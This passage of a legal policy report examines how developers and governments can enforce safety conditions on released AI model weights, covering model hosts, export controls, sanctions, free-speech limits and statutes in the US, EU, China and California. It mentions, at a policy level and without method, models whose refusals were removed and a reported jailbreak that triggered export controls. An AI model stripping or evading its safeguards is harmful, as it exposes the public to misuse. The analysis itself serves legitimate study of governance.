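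This is the clearest count of models moving from one host to another, and it is discouraging. Advance notice was fair to the uploaders, but it also gave them time to copy the models. The models went to a larger site whose policy emphasized consent, so the second host could have removed them under its existing rules. Transformer's later investigation, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, reported that the site hosted dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in violation of its policy.

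Enforcement was still patchy in 2026. In July, the European watchdog AI Forensics reported that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3 percent of tools had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still there.

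That figure isn't a count of violations. A model that never refuses can be useful for security testing or fiction, and Hugging Face's ban on content that "attempts to" generate malicious code doesn't clearly cover a general-purpose model that would generate it if asked. The model that Hugging Face removed was a much easier case because its seller had advertised the harmful use. The ban would give little help to a developer whose license forbids removing safeguards, because the host isn't applying the license.

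### Host immunity and the Digital Services Act

US law gives hosts wide freedom to remove models or leave them up. Under section 230 of the Communications Act, enacted in 1996, a court can't treat a host as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The section also protects a host that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. A developer therefore can't usually sue Hugging Face under state law for hosting a copy that violates the developer's license, and the uploader can't usually sue over a removal.

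Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. A developer whose secret weights have leaked still probably can't sue a US host that ignores its warning about the leak, because Congress wrote in the Defend Trade Secrets Act that the Act isn't an intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal statutes. A federal court in Massachusetts relied on that provision in *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018) to dismiss a trade secret claim against a website over its users' posts. The immunity is less certain for a host that runs the model, because a court might decide that the host helped to create the output.

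The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is more demanding. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must let anyone report such content electronically. A sufficiently precise notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could see that the content is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". The host must then act promptly or risk losing its protection from liability. It doesn't have to monitor everything users upload.

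Illegal content means content that breaks EU or national law, directly or through a related activity. A notice that alleges only a license violation probably doesn't qualify, because breaking a private contract doesn't make the file illegal. A claim based on the EU database right probably doesn't qualify either, because it would need a detailed examination that the Act doesn't expect of hosts. A developer has a better case against leaked weights if it can show clearly that they were secret and that someone stole them. A model that its seller advertises for hacking may also qualify, since supplying criminal tools is an offense throughout the EU.

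The Digital Services Act also requires hosts to apply their own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights, and normally to give the uploader reasons for a removal. Online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public, must also let both uploaders and people who filed a notice challenge a decision for at least six months. Either can take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding. Small companies are exempt from the platform rules. Cloud providers that only rent out computing power are generally exempt too, so a startup that loses its servers would get reasons but would have no right to an internal appeal.

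Neither system makes a host enforce a developer's safety conditions. Legislators can impose a particular condition directly on hosts. California will do this from January 2027 with a rule on labels that identify AI-generated images.

### Whether hosts are the best point of control

Hosts can act faster than courts and against people the developer could never identify. There are also few of them. Hugging Face alone has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). If the site removes a dangerous model, people can't find it by searching, and programs that automatically download it stop working. That should deter casual users, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

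The developer can make removal more likely by basing its complaint on the host's rules. A complaint to Hugging Face might identify the repository, quote the ban on malicious code, attach the advertisement that offers the model for attacks and point out that the license notice is missing. For an unaltered copy, the developer can also show that the file's digital fingerprint matches the official one. A moderator can check these points in a few minutes, but would probably put off dealing with an argument about covenants and preemption.

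The same discretion makes hosts unaccountable, particularly outside the EU. A host can remove a safety researcher's model as easily as one released by a criminal, and Civitai's decision shows that the pressure may come from payment companies that users never dealt with. Dependence on one dominant host makes this lack of accountability worse. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly promised that the site will continue to support models "from every model builder", but a user or developer would find it hard to enforce that promise.

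Published reasons and a real appeal would answer much of this objection, and EU law already requires them from larger platforms. Relocation is harder to deal with. Hosts could share the fingerprints of files they have removed, as some platforms do for child abuse images. This would have caught exact copies of Civitai's models as they arrived at Hugging Face. However, changing a single weight would defeat the comparison, and an uncooperative host could ignore the list. Hosts also cannot remove models that people share by torrent from their own computers.

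The effect of these conditions depends on the size of the model. The add-on files from Civitai are small enough to email, and many people can run them on a gaming computer, so removing them from a website mostly affects people who haven't yet downloaded them. The largest released models need several expensive processors, which most users rent from cloud providers. A provider can stop these users from running a model they have already downloaded by suspending their accounts. They can then look for another provider, including one in a country where the first provider's complaint would have no effect.

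## Export controls and sanctions

Export controls can bind everyone who handles a model, in any country and without a contract, whereas a cloud provider can suspend only its own customers. In the United States, however, these controls mostly stop applying once the developer has published the weights.

Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The main rules for commercial technology are the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

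### Exports, reexports and deemed exports

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as emailing a weight file from California to a company in Singapore. If that company sends the file on to Vietnam, the transfer is a reexport, and US law still applies even though no American took part. A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, such as in a developer's California office. It is treated as an export to that person's home country. Green card holders don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

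The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover weights either. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, which the rule does cover.

Whether a transfer needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS gives sensitive items an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item with no specific number can go to most places without a license. Exceptions include embargoed countries, companies on BIS's Entity List and anyone the exporter knows will use the item to make chemical weapons.

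Because of the reexport rule, export controls can bind a stranger who got an unpublished model from someone else, which a flow-down clause can't do. But only the government can enforce them, so a developer can report a violation but has no right to sue. Civil penalties don't require proof of intent and can reach $300,000, adjusted upward for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

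### The published exclusion

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes unclassified technology and software that is "published", meaning "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The listed examples include posting a file on a website open to everyone. Once weights count as published, nobody needs a license under these regulations to send a copy abroad, even to a company on the Entity List.

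The US Bureau of Industry and Security can require an export license while model weights are still on the developer's servers. An open release removes the legal basis for that requirement and puts copies in dozens of countries within hours, so most control is lost after publication.

BIS could narrow the exclusion for published material. Since 2020, files that a machine can use to make a gun have stayed under export control even after someone posts them online, and some published encryption software is also still controlled. A similar exception for weights would make later transfers illegal, but it wouldn't retrieve copies people already have.

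Safety conditions can affect whether weights count as published. A ban on cyberattacks shouldn't change their status, because it restricts how people use a model rather than whom they share it with. A flow-down clause does restrict dissemination, since users may share the weights only with the terms attached. BIS would probably accept the clause, though, because open-source licenses have similar requirements and developers generally treat software under those licenses as published.

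If the developer approves each recipient and forbids sharing, the weights aren't published. A developer that limits a release to preserve a trade secret therefore also keeps the model under export controls. A recipient who sends the weights to a prohibited destination risks a government penalty as well as a lawsuit.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the first US export control specifically for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the control covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and required a license for every destination. BIS used training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability.

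BIS excluded published weights from the rule because it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes the exclusion for leaving most open-source AI uncontrolled. Under the exclusion, a developer needed a license or an exception to send a very large model privately to one foreign company, but could publish the same model to the whole world without either.

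BIS never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. After a decision by the Government Accountability Office, the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 19, 2026. The rescission also removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

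### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, BIS cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model and not just to the chips that train it. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide.

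BIS used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The Harvard Law Review essay examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses and users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country and didn't identify a military-intelligence use.

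The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and expressly lets Commerce impose them by informing a person that a license is required. But it applies to technology that the government has identified through a process including public notice and comment, so a challenger would ask whether Commerce had completed that process for these models. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls unprecedented.

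Commerce then authorized access for specific trusted partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Foreign Policy In Focus's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. The day after the letter, the Chinese lab Z.ai had released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download. That release may have influenced Commerce's decision to lift the controls, but Anthropic's concessions are just as plausible an explanation.

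### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Paris sends a prompt to a model on a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The letter treated this access as a release of the model, though Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had previously taken a different approach to remote access.

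BIS's earlier statements support the critics. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the same reasoning applies to Fable users, because they see answers but never the weights, architecture or source code.

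The Commerce Department's best counterargument is that a rival can distill a model by training an imitation on its answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese labs do this. The essay responds that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. A model's explanation of how to build a missile guidance system could be as sensitive as a leaked blueprint. According to Just Security, the Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on arms export rules to test whether public models could produce such information. The theory would support controls on particular answers, but the June letter restricted whole models.

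A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Because Commerce lifted the controls a week later, the court may never decide whether access to a hosted model is an export.

### What the letter means for an open release

A developer about to publish weights couldn't rely on the argument about hosted access, because publication gives foreigners the model itself. The letter to Anthropic also showed that Commerce can act against a single company overnight, without first writing a rule for weights.

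Suppose a developer announces a release for Friday and receives a similar letter on Wednesday. The developer could argue that published weights fall outside the regulations, so it would never export a controlled item. Commerce would reply that the weights are unpublished until they are uploaded, and that uploading them for the world to download is the export it prohibited. The developer has a respectable argument based on the wording of section 734.7, but few executives would risk a criminal case to test it. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the ordinary process for challenging federal agencies in court, which leaves mainly claims that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

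A letter that arrived on Saturday would be too late for the published files. It could still cover unreleased versions and private technical help.

Commerce may also find it harder to settle with a developer that plans to publish its model. Anthropic could add safeguards to models on its own servers and keep them running. A developer that publishes its model could promise the same safeguards, but users could remove them, so Commerce might insist on delaying the release. In either case, the letter would bind only the developer, not the people who later download the model.

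### Where control remains after publication

Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is computing power, because running a large model or training it further still requires expensive chips.

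The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data center that provides a significant volume of computing to companies from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. A data center that starts serving such customers later also needs a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

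Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, at one data center or several linked ones. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, although running it takes somewhat more. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run several copies of a very large released model without coming near the threshold, if the data center had few other customers from the listed countries.

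*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing limits on chips and servers. The rule is much better suited to limiting the training of new models than the misuse of existing ones. It doesn't regulate weights, has no test for what a customer does with a model, and does nothing about a fraudster in Ohio or a criminal group in France.

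Some older rules also apply after publication:

- **Help from Americans.** Section 744.6 prohibits US citizens, residents and companies from knowingly supporting certain weapons programs and military-intelligence users. This can apply even if the item involved is outside the regulations. An American engineer could break the law by adapting a public model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency.
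- **Controlled answers.** If a user in Texas runs a released model, gets detailed missile designs from it and emails them to someone abroad, the email may be an illegal export. The designs aren't published just because the model is.
- **Private derivative models.** A US company that fine-tunes public weights and keeps the result to itself has a new, unpublished item. It may need a license to send that item to a restricted user.

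### Few safety conditions fit export rules

Export controls and sanctions restrict where technology goes, who receives it and a few serious uses of it. A typical safety condition applies to everyone, including people in the developer's own country, so only a small part of an acceptable use policy has an equivalent in export law.

| Safety condition | Nearest US export rule | What the rule misses |
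|---|---|---|
| No chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | License requirements for these end uses, and the ban on American support | A plot that stays within the United States |
| No military use | Limits on military-intelligence users in certain countries | The US military and most others |
| No cyberattacks | Controls on some hacking tools | Most attacks using a public general-purpose model |
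| No fraud or harassment | None | Everything |
| Keep the safety filter running | A condition in a license for unpublished weights | All published weights |

The last row offers the best opportunity, because when a transfer needs an export license, BIS can attach conditions to it, and breaking them violates federal law. In a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS agreed to consider exports of certain chips to China if the recipient had shown sufficient security procedures and the chips went through independent testing in the United States. It could likewise let a developer send unpublished weights to a hospital in India on condition that the hospital keeps a filter running and doesn't share the file. This condition wouldn't depend on copyright or on the hospital clicking to accept a license agreement. But BIS can impose such conditions only on transfers that need an export license,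 and most transfers of weights haven't needed one since ECCN 4E091 ended.

Extending export controls to public weights would be a poor way to enforce safety conditions. Just Security argues that attempts to keep open models from particular groups would be "porous and ineffective", and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks. A host would have to check every downloader's nationality, and Americans could still misuse the model.

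### Sanctions and informational materials

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Sanctions prohibit Americans from dealing with particular people, companies or countries. They can cover services as well as goods, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

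The International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. Congress added this exemption, the Berman Amendment, in 1988. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on it when they blocked the government's restrictions on TikTok, because the app carried users' videos. A developer could argue that a finished weight file is information too. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) would reply that a weight file is closer to a machine than to a book, and its regulations generally don't extend the exemption to software that is subject to export controls. Published weights aren't subject to those controls, which helps the developer's argument.

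OFAC applies the exemption to material that already exists, not to work made to order. Leaving a public model online where someone in Iran can download it is therefore much less legally risky than fine-tuning it for an Iranian bank. GitHub made a similar distinction in 2019, when it restricted private repositories and paid accounts in sanctioned places but kept public code available there.

Sanctions also generally require a foreign person to have an interest in some property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC couldn't block self-executing cryptocurrency programs that nobody could own or alter. Uncopyrighted weights that thousands of people already hold raise a similar problem. The government can sanction the company that made them, but the company probably has no property interest left in a copy on someone else's computer.

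Sanctions are more useful after serious misuse. Under an order on cyberattacks first issued in 2015, the Treasury can sanction a foreign group that used a released model to attack American hospitals. US cloud providers and hosts then have to stop serving the group, regardless of the model's license. This works only if investigators can identify the group and the accounts it uses.

### Proposals against Chinese open models

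Tech Policy Press reports that in 2026 some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Technology companies campaigned against the idea. A commentary in Lawfare predicted that the frequent release of highly capable open models would soon end because the American and Chinese governments each had their own reasons to want it to end.

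Putting a Chinese AI company on the Entity List would restrict what Americans can send to it but wouldn't stop them from downloading its models. To keep the models out, the government would need something like Executive Order 13873, which allows the Commerce Department to prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries. Commerce used this power in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software and supplying updates in the United States, but people could legally keep using copies they already had. Chinese weights that Americans have already copied to their own servers would keep working without updates.

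Such a ban would also apply based on a model's origin rather than its use, so a careful hospital running a Chinese model would lose access, while a criminal could switch to an American one. The Tech Policy Press article opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have the same legal duties to reduce risks as other AI companies.

### The EU and Chinese regimes

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) requires a license to export listed items that have both civilian and military uses. It covers sending software or technology electronically outside the EU and making it available online to people there. National authorities issue the licenses and set the penalties. The list had no entry for general-purpose model weights as of its 2025 update. Member states can also require a license for an unlisted item if, for example, it may contribute to chemical weapons. During the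 Biden administration, CEPA reported that the European Commission was finalizing a risk assessment to decide whether to impose export controls on AI.

The EU list also excludes technology and software "in the public domain", using nearly the same test as the United States, and a note adds that copyright restrictions don't remove an item from the public domain. If copyright doesn't protect weights, however, a flow-down clause restricts their dissemination only by contract, and an authority could argue that the note doesn't cover such a restriction. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because it would treat a freely downloadable model as secret.

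China is moving toward export controls specific to AI models. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalog of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. It would exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

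A ministry spokesperson said in 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licenses, usually with no real wait. The spokesperson also said that installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would be an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API (a connection to the developer's server) would not. China would therefore not control the kind of access that Commerce tried to control in June. The draft would also ban all exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, presumably with no automatic license available.

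Until the final catalog takes effect, exporters must already register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or authorize its use there. An open license that lets anyone in the world use a model looks like such an authorization, so a cautious Chinese lab would register a new release above the size limit. The form has fields for the recipient and the expected value of the export, which a lab can't sensibly fill in for a free public download.

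*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's longtime support for open models. The automatic license suggests that China would still allow open releases for now, but the lab would have to apply for the license, and the ministry could later start refusing. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), written two months before the draft, Cheung and Wang described a policy that points in this direction, under which China would release basic capabilities freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones at home.

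Like the US rules, the Chinese draft regulates the exporter. It places no new duty on a company in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model after a lawful release to keep the model's safeguards in place.

### The free-speech objection

A developer prevented from publishing its weights in the United States could argue that the government was censoring speech. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when export rules required a license to post encryption software online.

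Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that source code was expressive, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. It also held that the export licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by a court. The decision is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

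*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding in the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code but sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. It recognized that code also performs functions, which the government can have an interest in regulating.

Neither decision fits weights well, because a programmer can read Bernstein's code and learn how his method works, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. The government's best reply is that it wants to control what the file does when someone runs it, not any idea the file expresses. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to such a rule, which must serve an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied that standard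 and upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, giving considerable weight to the government's national security concerns.

The reply is weaker if officials object to particular information in a model's answers, because the restriction would then depend on content. American users may also have their own rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive political publications from abroad. That right could apply if the government banned a Chinese model for the opinions in its output.

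In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Ben Vagle says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. That is sensible, since the procedural problems in *Bernstein* would be fairly easy to fix. Congress could require written reasons, a short deadline for a decision and prompt review by a judge. A confidential letter that takes effect immediately comes with none of these, so a developer that received one before a release would probably do better to challenge the procedure than to argue that every control on weights is censorship.

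## Statutes that set the conditions directly

Export controls mostly bind whoever sends a model abroad. A legislature can go further and write a safety condition into a statute that applies to anyone who makes, changes, hosts or uses a model. Such a statute binds people without their agreement, whether or not anyone owns the weights.

Copyright preemption is a smaller problem for statutes than for licenses. It doesn't affect federal or foreign laws, and a state law requiring labels on AI-generated images covers something copyright law doesn't. But the developer gives up control, because public officials usually enforce the statute and the developer can do little more than report a violation.

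Lawmakers have taken three approaches. California required developers to put a safety condition in their licenses. The EU imposes duties on companies that substantially change a model, and California is about to impose one on model hosts. The UK has criminalized making or possessing a model built to produce child abuse images.

### California's license requirement

The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires developers to put a hidden, machine-readable label in the images, video and audio their AI systems produce, but not in text. The label identifies the developer, the system and the time of creation.

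A company that licenses an AI system from its developer could disable the system's ability to label AI-generated content. The original wording of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) therefore made developers "require by contract that the licensee maintain the system's capability" to add labels. If a developer learned that a licensee had removed this capability, it had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

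The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The license requirement then applied for less than two months before SB 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, replaced it on September 30, 2026, effective immediately.

| | August 2 to September 30, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Anyone whose system is publicly accessible in California |
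| When licensing the system | Require the licensee by contract to keep the labeling | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| On learning that a licensee has disabled the labeling | Revoke the license within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, end the licensee's authorization or send a notice of noncompliance |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | After a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back within 96 hours |
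| If the licensee does nothing | Government lawyers can seek an injunction | The developer must report a licensee that ignored a notice to the Attorney General |

The industry group TechNet complained in June that the bill "places the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The final Act doesn't require developers to monitor anyone. They must respond only when they know that an identifiable licensee has changed the system, which will be uncommon for released weights because developers often don't know who is running them.

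### What revoking a license achieves

If copyright doesn't protect weights, users never needed the developer's permission, and revoking it changes nothing by itself. Revocation mattered under the original Act only because the statute required licensees to stop using the model once the developer revoked their license. The legislature in effect gave developers a power that copyright probably doesn't. Henderson and Lemley criticize the Act for relying on licenses whose enforceability no court had tested.

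SB 1000 makes revocation less useful. The duty to fix the system or stop using it now falls on a licensee that "receives a notice", and a developer that only ends the license hasn't sent one. If the licensee ignores the termination, the developer can rely only on contract or a doubtful copyright. A developer of released weights should therefore send the notice, whether or not it also ends the license. If it released the model under Apache 2.0, whose permission is irrevocable, the notice is probably its only option.

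The Act doesn't define "licensee". Someone who clicked to accept a license is clearly one, but a startup that found the weights on an open page would say it took no license and needed none. SB 1000 may close much of this gap because it removed the user threshold. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the Act now covers any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A startup that retrains an image model and offers it to Californians has arguably produced such a system, so it must label the images itself, whatever the original developer does. No court has decided how much retraining is enough.

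The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and for developers each day counts as a separate violation. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. AB 853 let them seek injunctions against licensees, but SB 1000's rewritten penalty section omits that power. These officials may still be able to get an injunction under California's general law against unfair business practices. San Francisco's city attorney used that law in August 2024 to sue the operators of websites that generate nude images of real people. According to Henderson and Lemley, the complaint described how people had modified open-source models for this purpose, and the suit didn't depend on any model's license.

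### A possible conflict with gated releases

SB 1000 also bans developers from requiring personal details for access to a system, unless those details are "strictly necessary" for complying with the Act. This could be a serious problem for gated releases, many of which require a name, an employer and an email address, because a developer needs to know who accepted a contract to enforce it.

The developer can argue that it must notify licensees of their duties and so needs at least a way to contact them. It can also argue that a person who downloads weights is a licensee and not a "user", a word the Act doesn't define. Neither argument clearly justifies asking for a date of birth or a description of the person's research. Read literally, the ban applies even to text models, whose output needs no label, because the Act's definition of a generative AI system includes them. A release limited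 to vetted researchers should be legally safe, since that system isn't publicly accessible.

### What hosts must do from January 2027

Until now, hosts have mostly decided for themselves which models break their rules. From January 1, 2027, California law prohibits hosting platforms from knowingly making available a generative AI system that doesn't add the required labels. AB 853 defines a hosting platform as a website or app that lets California residents download a system's source code or weights, whether or not it charges for them. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers a hobbyist's website as well as Hugging Face. SB 1000 left the prohibition in place.

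The word "knowingly" means a host doesn't have to inspect every upload, but a precise complaint would make it hard for the host to deny knowledge. If someone removes a developer's labeling, the developer can send such a complaint without proving a breach of contract.

The rule fits released weights badly. Ordinary software often adds the label after the model produces an image, so the weights alone produce unlabeled images. On a strict reading, a host that knows this could not offer many common image models. A host would reply that the Act requires labels only where they are technically feasible, and that a repository complies if it includes the labeling software.

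Hosts may also argue that the rule conflicts with their federal immunity under section 230. A federal judge accepted that argument in August 2025 when striking down AB 2655, a California law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes. The label rule concerns software for download, not political speech, but a host could still argue that California is punishing it for publishing someone else's upload.

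Congress could also preempt the entire Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and California has kept legislating. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a growing tension in US AI governance. Anyone relying on the California Act should first check for a new federal statute or court ruling.

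### When modifying a model creates duties in the EU

The EU AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

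Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The European Commission (2025) explained in guidelines that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

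Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than that. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training data. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to reach the threshold. But a startup might remove the model's refusals with 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the original compute. The startup would have no provider duties under the threshold, even though it had made the model far more dangerous.

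The European Commission could still act, because the threshold is only indicative and the underlying test mentions systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* aren't legally binding, but the startup would answer that it had relied on them. The Commission also concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold and says it may change its approach.

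If a modifier crosses the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the European Commission treats the new model as posing it too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the risk-reduction duties.

Many modifiers also provide an AI *system*, such as an app built on the model, which is subject to separate rules. According to Mayer Brown (2026), an amending package called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but set December 2, 2026 as the start date for watermarking AI-generated content. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover watermarking. A startup that offers an image app in the EU therefore has this duty even if it never accepted the model developer's license.

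### Foreign developers and the EU market

The European Commission applies the provider duties wherever the provider is based. Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU places it on the market. The provider is the developer who uploaded the model, not the repository. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free of charge. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before release, unless an exemption applies.

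Under the EU AI Act, a developer that supplies a model outside the EU can avoid becoming its provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company counts as the model's provider. A license term excluding the EU therefore has a legal effect that doesn't depend on contract or copyright, because the Act shifts the provider's duties to the other company. The exclusion has to be complete, so Meta's policy for Llama 4 may not qualify. It withholds rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU but lets EU end users use products that contain them.

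Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. A recall order would remove a model from the developer's official page but would not remove the copies people already have.

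### Which license terms cost the open-source exemption

The EU AI Act partly exempts models released under a free and open-source license if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and doesn't charge for the model. The provider then doesn't need to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

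Safety conditions don't automatically disqualify a release from the exemption. The European Commission allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A license with such terms can therefore count as open source under the AI Act even though it fails the Open Source Definition.

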